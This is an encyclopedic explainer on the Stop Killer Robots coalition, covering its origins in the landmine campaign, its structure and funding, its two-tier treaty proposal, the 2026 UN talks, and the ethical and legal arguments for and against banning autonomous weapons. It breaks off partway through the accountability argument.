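# Stop Killer Robots: the global campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

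## Who runs the campaign and how it works

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants governments to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without further human approval. An armed drone whose operator picks each target does not qualify. The campaign asks states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so that people keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It began in October 2012 and now has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page. Governments have not agreed a treaty. UN talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, and governments will continue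 talking until 2028.

### The landmine precedent

Several of the founders had helped win earlier weapons bans, and they built the new campaign on the same plan. This approach, usually called humanitarian disarmament, seeks to ban or limit a weapon because of the harm it does to people, however useful soldiers find it. In *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (*Ethik und Militär*, 2014), Steve Goose, then head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, named the bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers as the models. Of the three, the landmine ban explains the most about how the campaign operates.

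*How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a paper by the German political scientists Rosert and Sauer (2020), retells that history and also criticises Stop Killer Robots. At the start of the 1990s, armies regarded landmines as lawful and indispensable. Human Rights Watch and other NGOs launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and more than a thousand organisations eventually joined. They published field-hospital data and photographs of people who had lost limbs, cited studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars, and drew up lists shaming some governments and praising others. They first tried the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty whose members decide by consensus. Its review conference of 1995–96 produced only weak restrictions, which treated "smart" mines differently from "dumb" ones.

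Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then announced a separate negotiation, the Ottawa process, in which only states that supported a ban had full voting rights and a two-thirds majority could settle a dispute. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States attended and tried to weaken the text. The willing states signed a treaty in December 1997, after fourteen months of negotiation.

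Campaigners argue that a treaty can work through stigma even if the largest military powers refuse to join. Goose argued in *Ethik und Militär* that once a treaty has made a weapon disreputable, even governments outside it tend to stop using and producing the weapon to avoid condemnation. Rosert and Sauer largely agreed about landmines, writing in 2020 that the Ottawa treaty had almost completely halted their use, production and trade.

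In 1995, states in the CCW agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers before armies widely used them. Human Rights Watch (2015) cited this as a model for banning autonomous weapons in advance. But the effort to ban blinding lasers was quieter than the landmine campaign. The International Committee of the Red Cross held expert meetings on how lasers affect the eye and persuaded governments one by one. The United States moved from opposing the ban to leading support for it.

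### How the campaign began

Academics raised the alarm first. In 2009 a small group set up the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which lists the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow among its co-founders. For some years they spoke mostly to other experts. Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign, called for a ban in an article of April 2011, and the British NGO Article 36 did so in March 2012. Rosert and Sauer judge that the subject gained political traction only when Human Rights Watch adopted it. They class Human Rights Watch as a "gatekeeper", an organisation so central to the field that its choice of issues guides other groups and diplomats.

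Representatives of seven NGOs founded the campaign at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. A month later Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report by the lawyer Bonnie Docherty. *Losing Humanity* argued that fully autonomous weapons would be inconsistent with the laws of war and would put civilians at greater risk, and it called for a ban on developing, producing or using them. Human Rights Watch said at the time that many experts expected full autonomy in 20 to 30 years, according to IPS's *Rights Groups Call for Ban on Futuristic Killer Robots* (2012).

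The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, a day after 60 people from 33 NGOs met there to plan. In the press release from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), as the coalition then called itself, Williams and Sharkey made different cases. Williams said that letting machines take life-or-death decisions on the battlefield "crosses a fundamental moral line", an objection that holds however well the machines perform. Sharkey stressed that he meant computer-directed weapons that find and attack targets after launch, not self-willed Terminators. His objection depended on the weapons' performance, because he worried that an enemy could hack, jam or fool them.

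The campaign got its first diplomatic opening five weeks later, in May 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council in which he shared many of the campaign's concerns. He asked for less than the campaign did, calling for national moratoria until international discussions had taken place. Goose wrote in *Ethik und Militär* that about two dozen governments responded by speaking publicly on the subject for the first time, and that almost none had done so before October 2012. In November 2013 the members of the CCW agreed to take up the question. Goose was not a neutral witness, but Rosert and Sauer report that governments agree almost unanimously that NGOs put weapon autonomy on the UN's agenda.

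### Who runs it

A steering committee of member NGOs takes the main decisions. It had nine members at the launch: Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36, Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi (now PAX), the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash scientists' conferences, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and the Association for Aid and Relief Japan. Amnesty International and SEHLAC, a Latin American network, had joined by October 2018, bringing the total to eleven, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018). The committee later shrank to nine and has since grown to twelve. Of the founding members, only the first five listed here are still on it. Newer members include a Nigerian youth foundation, the surveillance watchdog Privacy International and the Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai International.

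For most of its first decade, the campaign was almost a project of Human Rights Watch, where Mary Wareham coordinated it from 2012 until March 2021. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham* profile, she assisted Williams at the landmine campaign in 1996–97 and later set up Landmine Monitor, a research project that checks whether states comply with the landmine treaty. The coalition hired its first full-time employee only in June 2018, as Stop Killer Robots' *Our team* page shows. Mines Action Canada managed its money and staff.

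That arrangement has ended. The coalition, which has dropped "Campaign to" from its name, registered as an association in Switzerland in 2023. The association was dormant through 2024, and the coalition began operating through it in August 2025. The secretariat is in Geneva, where the CCW meets. Nicole van Rooijen has been executive director since January 2025. Unlike Wareham, who was a disarmament campaigner, she comes from humanitarian work and spent more than a decade at the International Committee of the Red Cross, with postings that included Afghanistan, Gaza and Colombia. In her first year, the coalition widened its mandate beyond autonomous weapons to other military uses of AI.

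### Members and money

The coalition has grown about sixfold since 2014. The figures below come from Goose's article, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons annual meeting* (2019), Rosert and Sauer, and Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025*.

| Date | Member organisations | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 50 | about two dozen |
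| November 2019 | more than 130 | 60 |
| May 2020 | 160 | 66 |
| March 2025 | 274 | 71 |
| December 2025 | 301 | 76 |

These totals are a rough guide to strength. The online campaigning group Avaaz, with nearly 69 million members, counts as one organisation, just as a small national peace group does. Joining was never hard either. At its launch, the coalition was open to any NGO, community group or professional association that backed a ban and was willing to work for one.

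The new association took in 1,199,228 Swiss francs by the end of 2025, about 721,000 of it in donations and most of the rest in grants. It spent about 481,000. Those accounts start in August, so they are a poor guide to what the campaign raises or spends in a full year. Most of the money came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, an umbrella body that distributes funds for donors who do not want to run their own foundation. The annual report does not name the original donors. The City and the Canton of Geneva also contribute, and a private Japanese donor, United Peace International, paid for some outreach in 2024–25. The campaign said its priority for 2025 was to find more donors and reliable funding for several years.

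The coalition passes some of its income on to members. Between June 2024 and March 2025 it gave them $232,280 in small grants for national work in 26 countries and a few regional and thematic projects. These grants help explain how a secretariat with a handful of staff can have people lobbying in Asunción and Freetown.

### What the campaign does

Much of the work is tracking what governments have said. Wareham did this early on. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020) includes a summary of country views with its account of one CCW meeting. A research team, Automated Decision Research, now keeps a public profile of every UN member state, plus Palestine and the Holy See. When 58 states sent their views to the UN Secretary-General for a report in 2024, the team found that 47 of the submissions supported some form of prohibition or regulation.

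Such tallies need care because the campaign has an interest in a high number and the categories are loose. Support for "some form of prohibition or regulation" can mean much less than support for a ban. The totals also vary with the question. The coalition's chair, Maria Pia Devoto, wrote in the 2024 annual report that over 120 states supported a new treaty, but Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published midway through the November 2026 review conference, gives a lower figure. The most likely explanation is that the second count included only the CCW's members or the states that spoke, since nothing suggests that twenty governments changed their minds.

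The campaign uses this knowledge to lobby diplomats, and it pays for members to travel so they can do it in person. In May 2025, it sponsored 19 campaigners to attend the first UN meeting in New York devoted to autonomous weapons. The night before the talks, campaigners and diplomats together watched the campaign's documentary *Immoral Code*, about whether it is ever acceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions. This personal, repetitive lobbying may be what the coalition does best. Rosert and Sauer note that states, especially from the Global South, routinely credit the campaign in official statements with influencing the Geneva process.

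Work on national parliaments has moved more slowly. Politicians who sign the campaign's parliamentary pledge promise to urge their governments to negotiate new law, but the pledge doesn't bind them to vote for it. By March 2025, 132 politicians from 17 countries had signed, and the coalition reported 41 signatures during 2025. Each signature can take considerable effort. In Paraguay, the digital-rights group TEDIC turned its office into an exhibition on AI and automated violence, which drew more than 200 visitors and gained the pledge one more signatory.

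In 2025 the coalition worked with the Italian asset manager Etica Funds to launch a statement for financial institutions that support a treaty, and presented it to a conference of faith-based and ethical shareholders. Stop Killer Robots called the response encouraging but did not say how many institutions had signed or how much money they manage, so it is too early to say whether the statement will influence arms companies. PAX, a member of the steering committee, also works on investment in arms producers.

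The rest of the campaign's outreach is to religious groups and young people. In 2025 it drafted a letter to Pope Leo XIV, congratulating him on his election and encouraging him to keep speaking about autonomous weapons. By the end of that year, its youth network had 210 members under 30 in 53 countries, who had sent the UN Secretary-General a submission on military AI and written a series of blog posts. It is difficult to trace any government's position to these activities, but through them the coalition has people in places where it has no member organisation.

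### Does the landmine model fit?

Rosert and Sauer think the campaign copied its predecessors too closely. They want it to succeed, and Sauer is a member of ICRAC.

Their main point is that autonomy is a function, not an object like a landmine, which a treaty can name and an inspector can hold. Engineers will soon be able to add autonomy to almost any weapon, and a crew might use it for one task and not for the next. Two drones that look identical may differ only in whether a person chooses the target. This makes autonomous weapons hard to stigmatize, because people would have to distinguish forbidden weapons from permitted ones by their software and how crews operate them.

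The campaign also has no distinctive injury to show the public. The landmine campaign had photographs of amputees, and the case against lasers rested on blindness, which anyone can imagine. Autonomous weapons wound people with the same bullets and explosives as other weapons, and in 2020 there were neither terrible pictures nor data showing a global crisis. The phrase "killer robots" compensates by evoking science fiction. It gets press coverage, usually with a picture of the Terminator, but it also lets opponents dismiss the talks as speculation about the future. Rosert and Sauer pointed out that at least one weapon already in service, the Harpy loitering munition, chose and attacked its targets without human intervention.

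They also doubted that there was enough political support to repeat the Ottawa process, which had produced the treaty banning landmines. Thirty CCW members backed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2020. Scholars of such campaigns estimate that about a third of all states, including some influential ones, must be on board before the rest begin to follow. Canada had led on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions, but both were quiet on autonomous weapons. The threshold is not absolute, however. Only 25 states had signed up to a declaration on cluster munitions when Norway invited governments to Oslo, and that process still ended in a treaty.

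They advised arguing from human dignity, because better software could one day overcome the objection that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. They wanted a treaty that requires states to keep human control, rather than a ban on a category nobody can define. They would also have stayed in the CCW and pressed its members to decide by majority vote, which they say the convention permits.

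Campaigners do not seem to have answered the paper by name. The closest reply is a study in which the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch concede that no single precedent fits, but argue that adapting old law is still faster than starting from nothing. The founders had already addressed the lack of victims at the campaign's launch in 2013, when Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada said the lesson of landmines was not to wait for a global crisis before acting. That is a good reason to want a treaty early, but it does not explain how to build public pressure without casualties to point to. The laser ban, the one case where states acted early, also had American support by the end.

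The campaign has moved towards its critics on substance. Rosert and Sauer saw it begin to embrace a duty of human control in 2019, and it now talks a great deal about dignity and "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data. But its largest founding member moved away from them on the choice of forum. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argued for negotiating outside the CCW, either independently, as with landmines, or through the UN General Assembly. In a statement to the CCW that month, Human Rights Watch (2022) credited the success of such processes to a common purpose, decisions by vote, firm deadlines and openness to all.

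The shortage of supporters is a weaker objection than it was. The ninety-eight supporting states make up about half the UN's membership, and Austria now looks like the leading state that Rosert and Sauer could not find. It hosted 144 states at a conference in Vienna in April 2024 and introduced the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025. But no government has yet followed Canada's example by opening treaty negotiations among willing states. The CCW has not started deciding by vote either, and Stanciuc reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations in November 2026.

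## What the treaty would forbid and require

The treaty that Stop Killer Robots proposes would cover many more weapons than it would ban. It would apply to every autonomous weapon. The campaign considers a weapon autonomous if sensor processing, rather than a person's immediate command, determines what it hits and exactly when and where.

This definition does not mention artificial intelligence, so it would cover even a heat sensor wired to a trigger. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Stop Killer Robots' briefing for diplomats, treats autonomy as a matter of how a user sets a weapon to function, as Rosert and Sauer do.

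### Meaningful human control

Article 36, the British NGO on the campaign's steering committee, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In a paper for diplomats that November, it set three conditions for an attack. The people responsible for the attack had to have adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why any specific object was proposed as a target. A human operator had to start the attack with a positive action, and the people responsible had to answer for the outcome.

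The campaign's current test allows more distance between the person and the target. According to Stop Killer Robots' 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, the user must understand how the system works, and the place where it will operate, well enough to anticipate an attack's effects and explain them afterwards. The system must be predictable and reliable, and the user must be able to limit how long and over what area it operates. The 2025 briefing adds that the user must also be able to limit the type of target.

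These conditions depend on one another. Suppose an officer sends a weapon to attack tanks in a valley for twenty minutes. She can make a fair judgment about what it will hit because she knows that it recognises tanks by shape and heat, that it sometimes mistakes tractors for them, and that the farmers have left. If the same weapon is allowed to roam the region for two days, what she knows about the farmers soon goes out of date, however well she understands the software. She doesn't know in advance which tank the weapon will hit in either case, and the present test doesn't require her to. The 2013 version, read strictly, did require this, and few autonomous weapons could have met it.

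The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. American officials explained in a 2018 paper for the CCW that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and the function within a weapon. An officer can exercise judgment when deciding to launch a weapon, even with no means of steering it afterwards.

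The two standards overlap a good deal. The 2023 directive requires realistic testing and training, and a weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for new instructions. But the directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, even those that target people. Senior officials must review most new systems before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review if the military need is urgent. The directive is also only a national policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without consulting another government.

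### From one ban to two tiers

In its early years the campaign asked for a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons". The scope of such a ban depended on how that term was defined. The British defence ministry, for instance, reserved "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon could do. Britain could therefore disclaim any plan to build such weapons without giving up any existing weapon. A broad definition would have covered defensive systems that navies had relied on for decades. In November 2019 the campaign published an outline of a treaty that combined a general duty to keep human control with specific prohibitions and rules for everything else.

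Diplomats call this a two-tier approach. In the campaign's version, the upper tier contains two bans. The first covers systems that do not allow meaningful human control, such as a weapon whose operating area or duration nobody can limit, or one that could switch to a different type of target during a mission without human approval. The campaign sometimes still uses its old term, "fully autonomous weapons", but only for this part of what it wants to prohibit. Under the 2024 submission, the environment of use also matters, which implies that a weapon acceptable in the open ocean could be unacceptable in a city.

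The other ban would cover every autonomous weapon that targets people, even one under human control, because the campaign considers it degrading to process human beings as sensor data. It would protect soldiers as well as civilians, and apply whether the weapon reacts to anyone, to members of a group or to one individual.

All other autonomous weapons would fall into the lower tier. States could keep them but would take on "positive obligations", meaning rules on design, development and use that put the control test into practice.

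### Five cases

Many warships carry a gun that tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires by itself, because the crew may have only seconds to react. Once switched on, it selects which missile to shoot and when, so it is an autonomous weapon. The treaty would regulate the gun rather than ban it, because it fires at objects, it defends a small area around the ship, and a crew that knows what else is nearby can turn it off. Regulation would still matter because the gun can hit the wrong target, as it did in 1996, when one on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target.

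The Harpy, the loitering munition that Rosert and Sauer cited, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. It also falls within the definition and attacks objects, but its status under the treaty would depend on how tightly its user can limit where and how long it flies. If the user can set a small area and a short flight, and knows which other transmitters are operating there, the treaty would regulate it. If it could stay aloft long after the user's information was out of date, the ban on uncontrollable systems would apply. The campaign has not proposed a maximum number of hours or square kilometres, so many weapons would fall between these two cases.

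The treaty would outlaw a sentry gun that fires at any person it detects, even if fences and warning signs surrounded it, because the ban on targeting people has no exception for weapons that are well controlled. The treaty would not cover the same gun if a guard watching a screen had to approve each shot.

The most difficult case is a drone that can complete its attack after losing its radio link, an ability that jamming has made valuable in Ukraine. If the pilot has already picked out a particular tank and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, a person has chosen the target, and the weapon probably falls outside the definition. If the drone flies on and looks for any tank, it is autonomous and the treaty would regulate it. If it looks for any soldier, the treaty would ban it. The Dutch chair of the UN expert group, Robert in den Bosch, drew a similar line in September 2026, according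 to an automatic United Nations transcript. On his reading, a weapon is autonomous if it decides what to attack within a category of targets, but not if military personnel have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

The last case is a software system called Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had used it to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

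Even if the report is right in every detail, the treaty would not cover Lavender. The software proposed names and a person approved each strike, which makes it a decision-support system. The campaign said in its 2024 submission that the systems Israel reportedly used in Gaza were not autonomous weapons. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name may be exercising less judgment than a warship's crew supervising its gun, but the treaty would cover only the gun, because its definition depends on whether a person approves the attack, regardless of how carefully.

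### The wider mandate

In 2025 Stop Killer Robots extended its work to AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and what it calls the automation of harm by armed actors. Its main demand is still a treaty on autonomous weapons. For the other systems, its new mission statement uses the looser phrase "legal and other norms".

Van Rooijen, the executive director, explained the reasoning as a "pipeline of harm". It starts when someone collects personal data without informed consent. Others then misuse the data to control people and feed it into algorithms that can single out individuals. An autonomous weapon is only the last stage. On this view, Lavender and a sentry gun are part of the same problem, even though people still do the killing when Lavender is used. The campaign's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also cited reports linking American use of military AI in Iran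 to serious harm to civilians.

The campaign objects to laws that regulate civilian AI but leave out the military, because technology passes between civilian and military uses. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that develops software for recognising people may therefore have to follow the Act's rules when it sells to a hospital or an employer, but not for a version it builds only for an army. Van Rooijen argued that the links between civilian and security uses are undeniable and that rules should address both.

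Extending the campaign to "automated harm" carries some risk, because the term has no boundary comparable to the campaign's definition of autonomous weapons, which took years to win broad acceptance. But if the campaign had covered only weapons that fire without human approval, it would have had little to offer on the military use of AI that attracted the most public attention in Gaza.

### The Red Cross and the UN text

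The campaign's closest ally on substance is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role as guardian of international humanitarian law, the laws of war. The ICRC set out a two-tier position in May 2021 and restated it in June 2026 in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. The members of the CCW adopted something much weaker that September, when their Group of Governmental Experts finished its "rolling text", a draft of what an agreement might contain.

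| | Stop Killer Robots | ICRC | Text adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Any that apply force from sensor inputs without an immediate human command | Any that select and apply force to targets without human intervention | Those capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention |
| Settings | War, policing and border control | Mainly war, with warnings about policing | War only |
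| Uncontrollable weapons | Ban if they do not allow meaningful human control | Ban if unpredictable | Restrictions if they cannot comply with humanitarian law |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | Ban | No ban |
| Other autonomous weapons | Users must understand the system and its context, and limit time, area and target type | Limits on targets, area, duration, situation and scale | Control and human judgment, to comply with the law |
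| Predictability and reliability | Required | Required | No reference |

The ICRC's case for banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons relies more on practical and legal risks than the campaign's does. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC said it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not endanger civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also expected the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. It proposed banning any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine.

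The ICRC would go further than the campaign's published test in one respect, by letting autonomous weapons attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, which can change. An army may borrow a civilian bus to move troops and then return it, and a weapon with the bus on its target list might strike it when it is full of civilians. Earlier drafts of the UN text included a version of this limit, but it was gone by July 2026.

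The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, shows how close governments had come to the campaign on the lower tier. It listed limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. It also called for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, and for safeguards to stop the system from significantly changing its own mission, including through machine learning during an operation. Most of this was advice, introduced by "should". Another part of the draft said states should carry out testing, training and measures against bias "in addition to their legal obligations". In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked delegates to delete that phrase because it wanted the measures to become legal rules.

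Governments instead weakened the text before adopting it, largely at the insistence of Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that governments removed references to design, development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and Human Rights Watch considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

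The text requires human control to keep the use of weapons lawful, so the requirement would lose its purpose if a machine could one day follow humanitarian law without supervision. But the campaign wants a person to make a moral judgment as well as a legal one, and warned in August 2026 that the focus on legal compliance was pushing this broader purpose aside.

The campaign's definition also depends on how a user has set a weapon to function, while the UN text's depends on what the weapon can do, a difference that could disadvantage armies. A sentry gun with an automatic mode would seem to count under the UN text even while a guard approves every shot. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), noted that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the final one requires only that components operate together.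 Sari argued that in a network where any of several sensors might supply the data for a strike, equipment that is not itself a weapon could become part of an autonomous weapon. States might then have to put it through the legal review that the laws of war require for new weapons. In den Bosch maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to develop an instrument but left its legal status unsettled, so even the adopted text may not be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were removed from the mandate in the last hours.

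### Is the standard too vague?

Critics say that "meaningful human control" sounds precise but leaves much unsettled. Nearly every government can endorse some kind of human control. Russia did so at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, but added that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Turkey accepted the expert group's text on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard. Governments had debated the meaning of a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", at the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Weeks later, Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal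 Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) still listed how to ensure human control among the main disagreements.

The campaign can answer that the phrase is a heading for conditions that are specific enough to apply. An army can show whether it tested a weapon where it intends to use it, whether the operator can set a boundary and a time limit, and whether the weapon can change its type of target on its own. The laws of war already use open standards. They forbid attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm compared with the military advantage, and nobody has ever set a numerical limit. Military lawyers apply the rule anyway, and courts have convicted people for breaking the laws of war.

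This is a good answer to the charge that the standard is empty, but the standard is still vague. In the 2024 submission, the user needs a "sufficient" understanding of both the system and the context, so one vague word has partly replaced another. The problem is worst for weapons that rely on machine learning, because even their engineers may be unable to explain why a weapon classified an object as it did. A treaty could reduce the vagueness with detailed rules for particular kinds of weapon, though governments would have to agree on them.

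The ban on targeting people depends much less on these judgments. Someone enforcing it would need to know what the weapon's sensors look for, but would not have to decide how much control is enough. Some cases would be disputed, such as a weapon that targets motorcycles, which are objects but rarely move without a rider. Still, the ban is the clearest rule in the campaign's proposal, and governments left it out of the text they adopted.

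## The case for a ban and the objections to it

Campaigners make four main arguments for the treaty, about dignity, law, accountability and security. The dignity argument supports the ban on weapons that target people, while the other three mainly support the demand for human control. Critics often respond to these arguments by saying that ordinary weapons and soldiers have the same faults. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller develops this response at length in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He accuses opponents of autonomous weapons of comparing machines with a calm, clear-sighted soldier who does not exist.

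### Dignity

1. Nobody may decide to kill a person without being able to grasp what that life is worth.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot grasp this.
3. It is therefore wrong to leave the decision to the weapon, however accurate it is.

Christof Heyns argued in his 2013 report to the United Nations that a human being has to take the decision to kill and bear the moral cost of each life lost, whether the dead are enemy soldiers or civilians. He called the point overriding, since no technical skill can justify machine killing if it is wrong in itself. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Heyns cited, argued that the laws of war implicitly require a human decision to use lethal force, so any death without one is arbitrary.

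The campaign also objects to reducing people to data, which it calls digital dehumanisation. An autonomous weapon that targets people has to match them against a profile, such as a body's heat, weight or sound. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) objects that developers decide long before any attack how the weapon will sort people, so nobody considers the individual either then or when the weapon fires.

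Campaigners also expect these profiles to fail some groups more often than others. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender. All three misclassified light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but two misclassified darker-skinned women more than 34% of the time. Human Rights Watch also expects more errors with some disabled people, including those with distinctive facial features. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) did much of the campaign's work on gender. Ray Acheson, who led its disarmament programme, pointed to American drone strikes in which officials treated men of fighting age as militants, and warned that software would contain the same assumption.

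These are reasons to distrust the technology, but they are separate from the dignity argument, which would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Better data might reduce the bias. Guessing a stranger's gender also differs from recognising a fighter, so we can't use the study to estimate how often a weapon would err.

The main objection is that a bomb or a mine understands nothing either. Heller notes that people under a B-52 at 25,000 feet are just as faceless to its crew, and that most American drone strikes have hit unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern. He also denies that an autonomous weapon decides anything, since it only follows rules that people gave it. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, argued that if dignity rests on our ability to make our own choices, every weapon violates it. Her post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018),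 does not state the ICRC's own view.

In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) asks from the victim's perspective, "what difference does the how make once you are dead?" He doubts that an instant death from a machine's bullet is worse than burning to death in an attack by a person. Heller adds that some victims might prefer to be killed by a machine, which feels no racial hatred and cannot ignore their pleas out of cruelty.

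Mines are the easier case for campaigners, because most states have banned them, and Heyns counted the lack of human judgment among the reasons. The bomber is a harder case, though campaigners can reply that its crew attacks a particular place on a particular day and can refuse to, whereas nobody makes any judgment about the person an autonomous weapon finds. Heller's example of gunners who use radar to fire back at enemy artillery weakens this reply, because they know almost nothing about who is beside the guns. The difference seems to be one of degree, and it is largest for a weapon that searches a wide area for people. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) gives another reply, which is that autonomous weapons dehumanise the killers as well, because the people responsible lose their moral restraint when killing becomes an authorised routine that technology carries out.

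The dignity argument is hardest to defend if autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, because anyone who holds its first premise without exception has to accept the extra deaths under a ban. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but still considers such targeting unethical. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018) advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons also violate dignity. Her advice seems right, since people who don't already share the intuition behind the argument have little reason to give up a weapon that saves lives.

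### Law

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians (distinction) and to avoid excessive civilian harm (proportionality).

1. Following these rules takes judgment about people's intentions and about context.
2. Machines cannot make such judgments reliably.
3. Armies that leave targeting to machines will therefore kill people unlawfully.

In the United Nations report, Heyns wrote that a machine would have to distinguish, for example, a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. It would also have to recognise a soldier who is wounded or starting to surrender. Judging proportionality may be harder still, because the value of a target changes during a battle. But Heyns thought a machine that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the laws of war.

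Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, uses the comparison with soldiers to argue against the campaign. Soldiers sometimes shoot too early out of fear, or commit crimes out of revenge or frustration. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he argues that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. It would not get angry, could combine information from many sensors quickly, and could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin says that if robots came to obey the law better than people do, there might be a moral duty to use them. He notes that Human Rights Watch had itself urged armies to use precision-guided weapons in cities.

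Scharre and Horowitz (2014) are also mainly concerned with precision in *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They credit guided munitions with greatly reducing civilian casualties over six decades, and fear that a ban on "killer robots" would cover these weapons too.

The campaign's present proposal addresses much of that fear, since it would not apply to a guided bomb whose target a person has chosen. Precision also does not replace judgment, because a missile can land within a metre of its aim point whether or not the people there are fighters.

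Arkin's case is stronger, but as he makes clear, it depends on engineers solving several profound problems, including target recognition. He did not expect such robots to be ready soon for counterinsurgency, where fighters hide among civilians. An army could also give the same software to a soldier as a warning system and gain some of the benefit without handing over the decision. Soldiers sometimes do better than the law requires. Horowitz gives the example of a soldier who spares an enemy who looks about to give up, whereas a robot would follow its orders and shoot. Heller thinks that fear and anger in combat do more harm than compassion does good, and the record of war crimes gives plenty of support for his view.

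Unlike the dignity argument, the legal argument depends on the state of the technology. Human Rights Watch finds it implausible that machines could ever make these judgments, but predictions about what software will never do have often been wrong. If an army could show in realistic tests that its weapon misidentified civilians less often than its soldiers did, most of the legal argument against using it in those conditions would no longer hold. This is why Rosert and Sauer recommend arguing from dignity, advice they had already given in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

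### Accountability

1. When a weapon kills someone unlawfully, some person should answer for it.
2. Courts cannot punish a machine, and they do not convict people of war crimes for results they could not have foreseen.
3. Autonomous weapons will sometimes kill unlawfully in ways that nobody foresaw.
4. Some unlawful killings will therefore have nobody to answer for them.

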